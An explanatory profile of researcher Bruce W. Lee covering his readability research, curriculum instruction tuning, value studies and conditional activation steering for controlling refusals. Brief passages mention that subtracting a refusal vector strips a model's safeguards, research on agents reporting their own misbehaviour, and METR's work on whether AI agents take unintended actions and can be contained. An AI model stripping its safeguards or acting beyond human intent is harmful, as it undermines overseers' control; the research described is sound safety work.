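# Bruce W. Lee: from readability research to steering and unlearning in language models

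## Who is Bruce W. Lee, and what has his career been so far?

Bruce W. Lee is a researcher in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. He began in readability assessment, the task of predicting how difficult a text is for a given group of readers, often as a school grade. His first papers on it appeared in 2020, when he was at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) and at LXPER, a company in Seoul. In 2023 he turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

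Two of his papers matter most for AI safety. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) presented a way to make a model refuse chosen kinds of request and answer the rest, without retraining it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make unlearning last. Unlearning is training meant to remove a capability or knowledge from a model. The first paper was published in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, who mentored Lee on the second, report that it was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2025, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers. Lee then wrote an essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, in which he doubts that anyone will find an unlearning method that is robust and takes little compute. He presents the essay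 as a personal account and does not speak for his co-authors, so it is the best single source for his own opinions.

Readers need a few terms to follow nearly all of Lee's work since 2023. A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It produces whole answers by adding each predicted token to the text and predicting again. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, which stay fixed while people use it. Its activations are the numbers its layers compute while processing an input, so they differ from one prompt to the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of data. Lee's steering paper is about activations, and his unlearning paper is mostly about what remains in the weights.

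### Penn and LXPER

Bruce W. Lee's career can be traced to 2020, when he and Jason Hyung-Jong Lee published two versions of the LXPER Index. *LXPER Index 2.0* (Lee and Lee, 2020), a workshop paper from December, described a tool that predicts which school grade in South Korea an English text suits. The paper lists Bruce W. Lee under both Penn's Department of Computer and Information Science and LXPER's research and development centre, and Jason Hyung-Jong Lee under LXPER alone. It gives no job titles, so it is unclear whether Bruce W. Lee was an employee of the company, an intern or had a looser connection to it.

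Their partnership lasted at least three years. *Bruce W. Lee*, his author page in the ACL Anthology (the online archive of computational linguistics papers), lists five papers by the two of them between 2020 and 2023. Yoo Sung Jang joined them for a 2021 paper that combined neural networks with handcrafted linguistic features, which are numbers computed from a text by human-defined rules, such as average words per sentence. Bongseok Yang joined them for a 2023 paper that compared how well seven language models work out the relation between two sentences when no word like "because" makes it explicit. Another 2023 paper presented LFTK, an open-source library that computes more than 220 handcrafted features. Lee is the first author of all eight papers on the page, including these five.

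His position at Penn is unclear. His speaker profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, lists him as a student there but gives no date or degree. He also gave Penn as his affiliation on the 2024 steering paper. In November 2025 he still listed it on the slides for Lee and colleagues' unlearning paper, alongside MATS, the AI safety programme in which he worked on the paper. By then he had been affiliated with Penn for almost five years. No public source shows which degree he was taking, when he enrolled or whether he has graduated. An American bachelor's degree usually takes four years, so he may have taken time out or started a second degree. He may also have kept the affiliation on a project that he began as a student.

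### The move to language models

Lee's change of subject shows in the titles of his papers. His bibliography on csauthors.net lists 17 different titles from 2020 to 2025, counting a preprint and its published version as one. Readability appears in several titles up to 2023 and in none afterwards.

The two interests overlapped in 2023, when Lee, Benedict Florance Arockiaraj and Helen Jin studied whether the truth of a language model's answer can be predicted from its style. They measured GPT-3's answers with 220 handcrafted features taken from the readability work. They called the evidence promising but warned that their dataset was small.

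Lee also worked with Hyunsoo Cho and Kang Min Yoo on *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2024), which ordered training questions by difficulty, from middle school to graduate level. Training in this order raised scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, by 2.98 points compared with shuffling the same material. Lee seems to have kept his interest in grading texts by school level after moving to a new field. The Anthology lists the three names without employers, so it is unclear whether he did this work as a Penn student, for a company or independently.

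Lee has continued to work with Cho. In 2026, Lee, Yeongheon Lee and Cho published a paper at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics on how little a model's moral values shift when users assign it different personas. A 2024 preprint on a very similar subject, *Language Models Show Stable Value Orientations Across Diverse Role-Plays*, looks like an early version of it. If so, Lee continued this work throughout his move into AI safety.

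Lee did the work for the steering paper during a summer internship at IBM Research, according to a footnote in the paper. The year isn't given, but it was almost certainly 2024, since the team tested Llama 3.1, which Meta released that July. His six co-authors, Inkit Padhi, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy, Erik Miehling, Pierre Dognin, Manish Nagireddy and Amit Dhurandhar, were all at IBM Research. Lee and his co-authors developed conditional activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour only when the input's activations match a chosen condition, and released the code through IBM.

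Lee also co-authored *Utility Engineering*, a February 2025 preprint about the value systems of AI models. The rankdblp page *Bruce W. Lee*, which ranks his publications, lists him fifth of eleven authors, with Mantas Mazeika first and Dan Hendrycks last. The preprint is weaker evidence of his own ideas than the papers he led.

### MATS

MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) is a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety. MATS says each cohort spends 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, and selected scholars can then continue for another 6 to 12 months in London. In a call for applications, it said it had supported more than 500 researchers and that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. The programme seems to have become a common way into the field, though these figures come from its own recruiting material.

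Lee joined Team Shard, the group that Turner and Cloud run within the programme. Turner and Cloud's *Team Shard* lists "Bruce Lee" in the cohort MATS 7.0, with the unlearning paper beside his name. It gives no dates for 7.0, but it dates MATS 6.0 to summer 2024 and MATS 8.0 to summer 2025, so his cohort fell between the two, which fits the paper's appearance in June 2025. Cloud had been a mentee in 6.0 and became co-mentor at the start of 7.0.

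Lee and the IBM team had already built on Turner's research by adding the condition to activation addition, a method that Turner and others published in 2023. Lee did not work on steering in the new project. Turner and Cloud each meet every scholar for about 45 minutes a week. In a testimonial for them, Lee wrote, "I learned how to make progress when everyone in the room is uncertain."

Lee's coauthors on the unlearning paper were his two mentors, Addie Foote, Alex Infanger, Leni Shor, Harish Kamath, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Bryce Woodworth. He thanks all eight by name at the end of his essay. MATS's own entry for the paper lists five of the coauthors as fellows but leaves out Lee, the first author. This is probably an oversight, because his mentors state which MATS cohort he was in and he put MATS on his slides.

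Lee then did another MATS project, with the AI safety researcher Tomek Korbak, which led to two papers in 2026. In one, Lee, Chen and Korbak trained AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) to report their own misbehaviour. In the other, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, with Lee as third author, measured how much models can control the reasoning they write before answering.

Chen, the co-author on both papers, is Chen Yueh-Han, who is listed among the MATS fellows as John Chen. Robert McCarthy was the third fellow on the second paper, and its other authors were He He, Ian Kivlichan, Bowen Baker, Micah Carroll and Korbak. MATS does not give a cohort number for either paper. Lee may have worked on them during an extension of MATS 7.0 or during a later place on the programme, but no public source confirms either.

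### METR

In late November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) listed a Bruce Lee among its technical staff. METR is a nonprofit that assesses the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Its central question is whether the companies that build AI agents are on course to lose control of them. For most of its history, it measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research without human help. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them.

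METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its funding sources matter because it judges these companies' products. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the frontier ones, but it does use free access to their models, which is worth a good deal because it runs them so heavily.

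No public source directly establishes whether METR's Bruce Lee is the author Bruce W. Lee. According to METR's two-sentence staff biography, *Bruce Lee*, he works on getting useful work safely out of frontier AI systems, "primarily by monitoring and assessing them", and academic conferences have highlighted his earlier work several times. The biography doesn't include any paper titles, a university or a middle initial.

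The evidence that this is one person is still fairly strong. The missing initial matters little, because he also goes by "Bruce Lee" in this field. MATS lists "Bruce Lee" as the fellow on a paper signed "Bruce W. Lee", and Turner and Cloud use the short form too. The subject also fits closely. Both papers with Korbak are about whether people overseeing an AI system can find out what it is doing, which is what METR means by monitoring in its description of the job. The NeurIPS spotlight would be one of the conference highlights, though it cannot account for "several" alone. However, Bruce Lee is not a rare name. The identification is very likely right, but it rests on name and subject, and confirmation from Lee or METR would be better evidence than all of this.

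If it is right, he probably joined METR between November 2025, when his slides listed only Penn and MATS, and November 2026. METR does not publish staff start dates, and people often present a paper under the affiliation they had when they wrote it, so he could have joined somewhat earlier.

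## What did his research on readability find?

When Lee began working on readability, the usual yardstick was a formula from 1975. J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues had derived it for enlisted personnel in the US Navy. The Flesch-Kincaid formula turns two averages into an American school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A 100-word passage with 5 sentences and 150 syllables averages 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. The formula gives 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about 9.9, which is roughly the end of ninth grade. The two averages are rough substitutes for grammar and vocabulary, since long sentences tend to have complicated grammar and long words tend to be rare.

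### English texts for Korean pupils

How well these substitutes work depends on the reader. According to *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025), the coefficients of the classic formulas come from comprehension data on native English speakers, who learn words from many sources. Korean pupils get most of their English from school and learn its words in the order of a national curriculum. Syllable counts therefore don't capture that a short word introduced in eleventh grade is hard for a ninth-grader, while a long word from an early textbook is easy.

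*LXPER Index* (Lee and Lee, August 2020) presented a first model for these pupils. For version 2.0, Lee and Lee studied 35 features. Some came from the old formulas, and others counted the words in a text that belong to each level of a graded list of 30,608 words from the Korean curriculum. The best single predictor of a text's grade was its number of words from the level for grades 9 to 11, with a correlation of 0.53. Two features from the old formulas, words per sentence (0.51) and syllables per word (0.50), predicted grade almost as well. Lee and Lee dropped six features that overlapped with others or barely correlated with grade, and kept the other 29.

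They also expanded the training data, which in the first version had 2,760 texts, only 17 of them for seventh grade. They added about 900 from middle-school textbooks and give the new total as 3,700, although their counts for each grade add up to 3,394. Finally, they switched from linear to logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a text belongs to each grade. It does not assume, as linear regression does, that the step from grade 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 11 to 12.

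The test used 540 other texts, 90 for each grade from 7 to 12. These are the average grades that each method gave them:

| Actual grade | Flesch-Kincaid | Dale-Chall | LXPER Index 1.0 | LXPER Index 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.89 | 5.38 | 9.21 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 5.44 | 5.02 | 9.43 | 8.45 |
| 9 | 5.78 | 5.53 | 9.86 | 9.04 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 7.95 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 9.66 | 7.57 | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| 12 | 9.21 | 7.31 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
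| Average error | 2.10 | 3.04 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

Dale-Chall is another classic formula, based on sentence length and unfamiliar words. The average errors in the last row are calculated from the mean prediction for each grade, so ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low. If a model rated half the ninth-grade texts at 7 and the other half at 11, its mean would be 9 and its error would be zero. A teacher therefore can't use the 0.34 to judge how far off the rating of a single text might be.

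The comparison is also a little unfair to Flesch-Kincaid, which predicts American grades, because an English text written for Korean ninth-graders need not suit American ones. A more serious problem is that Flesch-Kincaid rates the twelfth-grade texts (9.21) as easier than the tenth-grade ones (10.6), while LXPER Index 2.0's ratings rise with every grade. However, the texts for grades 7 to 9 came from textbooks and those for grades 10 to 12 from official mock exams, so LXPER Index 2.0 may have partly relied on differences between textbook and exam prose. Among the exam texts alone, its ratings rise only from 10.5 to 11.6.

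### Adding features to a neural network

LXPER Index used only features that people had defined. By 2021 researchers were also grading texts with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which learn their own features from data. Lee, Jang and Lee (2021), in *Pushing on Text Readability Assessment*, combined the two approaches in a hybrid. Their best-known version works like this:

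1. LingFeat, a program the team wrote and released, computes 255 handcrafted features of a text.
2. RoBERTa, a transformer that the team fine-tuned on graded texts, gives a probability for each difficulty level, for example 10% beginner, 70% intermediate and 20% advanced.
3. The program adds these probabilities to the list of features, as if they were a few more features.
4. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, takes the whole list and picks the level.

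Most of the 255 features came from earlier research. The new ones describe how a text's content is spread over topics. A topic model, trained on Wikipedia or on a readability dataset, estimates the probability of each topic in the text, and the program sorts these from largest to smallest as p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. "Semantic richness" is the sum of each probability times its rank, Σ pᵢ × i. A text with topic probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 1.4, and one that splits evenly over four topics scores 2.5. "Semantic clarity" is the average gap between the top topic and each topic on the list, including itself, (1/n) × Σ (p₁ − pᵢ). It is about 0.37 for the first text and zero for the second, which has no main topic. A third measure, "semantic noise", is the kurtosis of the list, which measures how heavy its tail is.

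The hybrid reached 99% accuracy on OneStopEnglish, which Justin Lee and Sowmya Vajjala (2022), in *A Neural Pairwise Ranking Model for Readability Assessment*, describe as 189 articles from *The Guardian* that teachers rewrote at three levels. Bruce Lee's team called this a "20.3% increase", meaning 20.3 percentage points over the previous best of 78.7%. RoBERTa alone scored 96.5%, so 17.8 of those points came from using a better transformer and 2.5 from adding the handcrafted features and the forest. The team tested on a tenth of the 567 texts in each of five rounds, so 2.5 points is about seven texts in all. They also tried every combination of four transformers, four conventional classifiers and 14 sets of features, and choosing the best of 224 combinations tends to overstate the winner's accuracy.

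The features added less on WeeBit, a larger dataset of 3,125 texts in five levels for ages 7 to 16. The best hybrid scored 90.5%, compared with 88.9% for BART, the transformer it used, and 85.7% for the best earlier system. The clearest gain was on the smallest dataset, 300 texts from Cambridge English exams, where adding the features raised RoBERTa's score from 68.0% to 76.3%.

Tovly Deutsch, Masoud Jasbi and Stuart Shieber had tried a similar combination in 2020 and found that handcrafted features brought no gain once a neural network had enough training data. Lee and colleagues responded that features help when data is scarce, and tested this by training models on between 50 and 750 WeeBit texts. The hybrid beat BERT, an older transformer, by 1 to 5 points at every size, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. With 750 texts, the hybrid reached 85.8%, matching the best earlier result on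 the full training set.

The two teams disagree less than it first appears. Deutsch's team seems to be roughly right about datasets as large as WeeBit, and Lee's about smaller ones. Lee's team also traced some of the difference in scores to Deutsch's team cutting each text off after 128 tokens, which shortened 2,374 of the WeeBit texts. But *FPT* (Ziyang Wang, Sanwoo Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a model had only a handful of examples, earlier ways of adding linguistic features gave unreliable results and sometimes made the model worse.

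Lee's team did not test whether a hybrid trained on one dataset could grade another, because different experts had set the levels in each and level 3 in one might not match level 3 in another. Lee and Lee (2023) avoided this problem in *Prompt-based Learning for Text Readability Assessment* by asking only which of two texts is harder. They fine-tuned BART and T5, two models that generate text from text, to answer questions such as "Which text is more difficult?" Depending on how the question was worded, T5's accuracy on OneStopEnglish ranged from 52%, about chance, to 83%.

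After training on OneStopEnglish and then on Newsela, a collection of news articles rewritten for several school grades, BART picked the harder Newsela text 99.6% of the time. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, without any training, scored 98.6% on Newsela and 97.8% on OneStopEnglish. The formula probably does well because it measures sentence and word length, and people who simplify an article shorten both. The trained models may have had an advantage because Lee and Lee listed each pair in both orders before dividing the pairs at random, so a test pair could also appear in training in reverse order.

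Datasets that the models had not seen in training were a harder test. On 69 stories from the American Common Core standards, no trained model beat the formula's 79.8%. On the Cambridge texts, BART trained on Newsela scored 88.3% against the formula's 80.8%, so it had learned something that sentence and word length leave out. Lee and Lee admitted that the old formulas were surprisingly hard to beat, and that knowing which of two texts is easier has little practical use. *Traditional Readability Formulas Compared for English* (Lee, 2023) recalibrated the coefficients of five of these formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid.

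### LFTK

The feature toolkit has probably been the most durable result of this period. Researchers had been computing the same feature in different ways, and even "average words per sentence" could vary from one paper to the next. Lee and Lee (2023) collected 220 features in *LFTK*, an open-source library with fixed names and definitions.

The library has 65 basic features and builds the other 155 from them. For instance, it divides total words by total sentences to get words per sentence, and combines those two counts with total syllables to compute Flesch-Kincaid. It computes each basic feature once and reuses it, so it can process 1,000 words in about ten seconds, not counting the time that separate software takes to parse the text. A derived feature works in another language only if all the basic features it uses do. Nouns per sentence works in many languages, but Flesch-Kincaid does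 not, because the syllable counter is only for English.

Lee and Lee then checked how well the features correlated with human labels on four tasks. Characters per word correlated with reading difficulty at 0.72. The number of different words correlated with student essay marks at 0.83, but total words did nearly as well at 0.81, so much of this may reflect essay length. Individual features were much weaker indicators of fake news, where no correlation exceeded 0.10 in either direction, and of hate speech, where the strongest was −0.17.

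Other researchers have kept using the library. *MedReadMe* (2024), a study of how readable medical sentences are, used all 220 LFTK features and the 255 from LingFeat. *Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment* (Wong and Tanner, 2026) used LFTK on sentences in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. The best transformer for each language graded 53% to 64% of the sentences correctly, compared with 44% to 51% for the best classifier built on the features.

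Wong and Tanner used the features mainly to study what the transformers, which predicted better than the features could, had learned. They picked sentences that scored high on a feature, such as length, found the matching direction in the transformer's activations, and checked whether shifting the activations in that direction changed the predicted level. They found signs that transformers respond to length, grammar and variety of vocabulary, much as the older classifiers do.

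### From grading texts to language models

Lee applied the features to language models almost immediately. In *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023) asked four sizes of GPT-3 the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They trained a classifier to label each answer truthful or untruthful from its style alone, as measured by LFTK. The classifier was right 75.6% of the time for Davinci, the largest model.

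That result is less impressive than it sounds. Davinci's answers were untruthful in 642 of 836 cases, so always guessing "untruthful" would be right about 77% of the time. For Ada, the smallest model, the same guess would score 69%, equal to the classifier. The classifier beat this guess only for Curie, the second largest model, with 78.7% against about 76%.

The classifiers scored only 26% and 24% when the team trained them on one set of questions and tested them on another, probably because they had mostly learned which label was more common. A classifier that called everything truthful would score about 23% on Davinci's TruthfulQA answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the labels were lopsided and that their detector often favoured a single answer, but they still called the results promising, which was too generous. The paper and the weak fake-news correlations in LFTK both give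 little reason to think that style reveals whether a statement is true.

Lee's other idea from education worked better. *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (Lee, Cho and Yoo, 2023) applied school grading to a model's training data. Lee worked on the paper as a visiting researcher at NAVER Cloud, part of a Korean internet company, and it appeared at a conference in 2024. The team took course descriptions in 45 subjects and had ChatGPT extract 5,600 concepts from them. ChatGPT then wrote questions about each concept at three depths: remembering, understanding and applying it. The team removed questions that didn't match relevant Wikipedia passages, leaving about 66,000 question-and-answer pairs.

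They then fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same data in different orders. The best order mixed all the subjects while moving from remembering to applying. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the model scored 54.99% before this training, 54.76% after training in random order and 57.74% after training with this curriculum. On TruthfulQA, the curriculum beat random order by 4.76 points.

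Training on one subject at a time worked much worse. The model scored 55.63% on MMLU and did worse than with random order on two science tests. Lee and colleagues suggest that this has to do with batches, the groups of examples a model learns from at each step. If the data comes subject by subject, each batch covers few subjects and pulls the model towards them. The order of difficulty within each subject also gets lost, because a large batch contains several levels at once. When the subjects are mixed, every batch covers all of them and difficulty still rises overall.

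The gain is modest, and the published comparison of orders covers only one size of model. The team mentions encouraging pilot results on models of 60 to 70 billion parameters but did not publish them, and expects the effect to shrink as models grow. They also concede that what is difficult for a student may not be for a language model. *LXPER Index* could rely on grades that the Korean school system had set for its own pupils, but nobody had established that a human curriculum suits a language model. *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning* (2025) makes the related criticism that a difficulty scale fixed in advance is too rigid, because the order cannot be adjusted during training.

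## How did he study and steer the behaviour of language models?

Lee's work on language models from 2024 includes studies of their default behaviour and a method for changing it. The method, conditional activation steering (CAST), is better known in AI safety than the studies, and other researchers now often test their own methods against it.

### What models do by default

*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) tested whether models trained only on text learn how words look and sound. Lee and Lim wrote ten sorting tasks, each with a simple hidden rule, such as whether a sentence ends in punctuation or whether two words rhyme. They gave each model 50 sorted examples, then had it sort new ones into group A or group B. People got everything right. GPT-3.5 averaged 52.3% and Llama 2 70B averaged 44.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

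Lee and Lim concluded that text alone leaves out something that people learn through their senses. But in the same paper, GPT-4o scored 75.0% and Claude 3 Opus 76.2%. Their ability to process images does not clearly explain these scores, because an open model with vision added scored only 54.9%. Lee and Lim say they do not understand the two high scores. They hid the rules on purpose, and accept that a model could work out the answers step by step if the prompt revealed the rule. The low scores may therefore show that models from 2023 and early 2024 were bad at spotting this kind of rule, not that they lacked the knowledge.

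*Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (preprint 2024, conference paper 2026) examines how personas affect language models' answers to questionnaires about values. Lee, Lee and Cho gave seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, 200 random personas that varied in traits such as age, religion, country and job. Each model answered two standard questionnaires on a six-point scale. On average, about 60% of a model's answers to a given question fell on the same option across personas.

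Answers about harm and fairness moved least. Religion affected some values. In the three models where the team could check, the average score for "tradition" was 2.48 for non-religious personas and 4.32 for Orthodox ones. Lee and colleagues report that three separate sets of personas gave almost identical averages, with correlations of about 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an average over 200 random personas would be stable even if each persona changed the answers a lot.

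Lee also contributed to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of model values. The researchers had 23 models choose between pairs of events from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models of the time, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas random choices would produce cycles in 25%. Some of the preferences were unwelcome; for example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

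Lee, Lee and Cho suspected that prompts are not enough to steer a model on ethical questions and that a deeper intervention may be necessary. CAST is one such intervention, although Lee and his co-authors built it to steer refusals rather than values.

### Ordinary activation steering

A model's activations at each layer form a vector, and some directions in that space go with recognisable behaviours, such as refusing a request. In activation steering, a researcher finds such a direction and adds it to the activations while the model runs:

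h′ ← h + α · v

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. If α is too small, nothing much happens, and if it is too large, the text stops making sense. The weights do not change, so the model still has the ability that it is refusing to use. (Removing an ability is a different problem, which Lee took up later.)

The problem with this method is that it changes every answer. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector to Qwen 1.5 1.8B, a small model from Alibaba, the model refused all the harmful prompts in their test and 96.4% of the harmless ones. It refused, for example, to name two countries that use the euro.

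### How CAST decides when to steer

CAST, which Lee developed during his IBM internship, still uses a behaviour vector v to determine what to change. It adds a second vector, the condition vector c, to determine when to apply v.

Both come from pairs of contrasting texts. For refusal, the team took 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and combined each with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a willing answer ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 pairs. For the condition "this prompt is harmful", they used Sorry-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests in 45 categories. Another model, Mixtral, wrote 90 new prompts per category, and the team paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a random harmless one from Alpaca.

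The team ran these texts through the model and recorded the activations at each layer. They averaged the activations over the attached opening words for the behaviour vector, and over the whole prompt for the condition vector. They then subtracted the overall mean and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. If the contrast between the two kinds of text is the biggest difference in the data, this direction captures it. Each layer gets its own behaviour vector and condition vector.

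When a user sends a prompt, CAST applies this formula:

h′ ← h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

The term proj_c h is the projection of the activation onto the condition vector, meaning the part of h that lies along c:

proj_c h = ((c ⊗ c) / (c · c)) h

This equals c multiplied by the number (c · h) / (c · c). The function sim is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The step function f gives 1 if the similarity is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

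Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the calculation works the same way in two. Suppose h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0). The projection of h onto c is (3, 0). The dot product of (3, 4) and (3, 0) is 9 and their lengths are 5 and 3, so the similarity is 9 ÷ 15 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, f is 1 and steering switches on, so if v = (0, 1) and α = 2, the activation becomes (3, 6). With a threshold of 0.7, f is 0 and the activation stays at (3, 4).

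An activation of (−3, 4) would also score 0.6, because its projection is (−3, 0). The formula measures how much of the activation lies along the condition vector, in either direction.

In practice the team used a slightly different similarity, sim(h, tanh(proj_c h)), because they found its behaviour more predictable. The tanh function squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. This doesn't affect the example, since (3, 0) becomes about (0.995, 0), which has the same direction. In a vector with thousands of dimensions, tanh shrinks large numbers more than small ones, which can change the vector's direction and therefore the score.

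A search program chooses the layer and the threshold that best separate the training prompts. It also chooses whether steering switches on above or below the threshold, because at some layers the prompts that should trigger steering score lower than the others. For Hermes 2 Pro, a version of Llama 3 that another group had fine-tuned, steering switches on when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048.

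The margin between prompts that trigger a refusal and those that don't can be very small. In *CAST*, a demonstration by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, Hermes 2 Pro refuses legal questions when the similarity falls below 0.038. Four legal prompts scored between 0.030 and 0.035, and the model refused or hedged. A request for a short story about a dog scored 0.0394, only 0.0014 above the threshold, so it did not trigger a refusal.

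CAST checks the condition only once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST adds the behaviour vector at the chosen layers for every token of the answer. The single check saves computation but prevents CAST from reacting when an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer.

### Did it work?

The team tested the "harmful" condition on seven open models with 1.8 to 32 billion parameters, using 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

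| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, ordinary steering | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, ordinary steering | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
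| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

CAST kept most of the extra refusals of harmful prompts and removed nearly all the refusals of harmless ones. The results are close to those of safety-trained models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 76.2% of the same harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. CAST performed worst on harmless prompts with Zephyr, which refused about one in 15.

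The test was easy, though. Mixtral had written the training prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench questions, and the harmful test prompts also came from Sorry-Bench, so many of them probably closely resembled training prompts. The harmless prompts came from a different dataset and were mostly about unrelated topics such as computer networking or world religions. A switch that responded partly to differences between the two datasets would also have done well.

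The team's method of counting refusals probably also inflated the rates. The team counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it one or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "harm", "illegal" and "consequences". A model that explained how to commit a crime and then warned of the consequences would have counted as refusing. The same rule applied before and after steering, so it is unlikely to explain gains as large as Hermes 2 Pro's 64 points, but the true rates may be lower throughout.

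The percentages also don't measure whether the refusals made sense. In the IBM demonstration, Hermes 2 Pro with ordinary steering answered a request for a dialogue about cats with "I am a bot, but I can't ask you to do that." CAST uses the same refusal vector, so its refusals can be just as odd. Its reply to one legal prompt began "I am not an AI".

### Rules with several conditions

A company may want its chatbot to refuse to discuss some subjects that are not generally harmful. The team therefore had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary Alpaca instructions to be about sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice, and extracted a condition vector for each subject.

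These vectors can be combined like conditions in a computer program. Under the rule "if hate speech or legal opinion, then refuse", f is 1 when either similarity passes its own threshold. Llama 3.1 already refused hate speech and crime planning, and the team could make it refuse legal and health questions too, while it still answered ordinary ones. Subtracting the refusal vector makes a model answer requests it used to refuse, so the same software can also remove safeguards. Rules that both added some refusals and removed others worked less well, because they could conflict.

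Reversing the comparison restricts a model to one subject. With the rule "if *not* health advice, then refuse", it answers health questions and little else. This kind of rule also worked on four subjects missing from the training data, including gambling and malware. It worked better when the permitted subject was very different in meaning from the rest. For example, restricting a model to hate speech was easier than restricting it to legal opinions. In most categories, CAST beat a prompt that told the model to stick to one subject.

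### Limits

Lee and his co-authors say that CAST is highly sensitive to its settings. Useful thresholds vary by model, from 0.0 to 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and from 0.4 to 0.6 for Zephyr. A person still has to choose the layers and strength for the behaviour vector by trial and error. Lee and his colleagues also say that their refusal vector is imperfect, so a model may fail to refuse even when the switch works correctly. Giving CAST more examples stops helping fairly soon, which they attribute to its reliance on concepts that the model already represents; it cannot detect a subject that the model does not represent clearly.

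The paper does not address a further objection, that steering adds little if the only aim is refusal. Once a program has detected a forbidden request, it could send a fixed refusal without steering the model, and the user would get a clearer message. CAST is easier to justify for behaviours that no fixed reply can supply, such as a change of tone. Lee and his co-authors expect the switch to work with other steering vectors, but they tested it only with refusal.

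### What became of CAST

ICLR made the paper a spotlight in 2025, which could be another of the conference honours in METR's biography of Bruce Lee. Lee is the listed author and maintainer of *Activation Steering*, the IBM library that accompanies the paper. A July 2025 update fixed a bug in how the library centred the data before the principal component analysis. In August, another changed the default method to give results "closer to those reported in the paper". Anyone who used the default settings before then may have tested a somewhat different and perhaps weaker version of CAST.

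IBM has since built a broader toolkit, described in *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), that can steer a model through its prompt, its weights, its activations or the way it picks each token. Three of Lee's CAST co-authors worked on it, but Lee did not. The toolkit includes CAST and has a standard component, called a gate, that decides when to steer. In older methods such as activation addition, the gate is always open.

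Researchers elsewhere have also adopted conditional steering. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering's side effects, includes CAST-style gating among the three settings it compares. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a classifier to detect prompts about shutting the model down, then makes the smallest effective change to the model's activations. It does not present conditional steering as new, which suggests the idea had become ordinary within two years.

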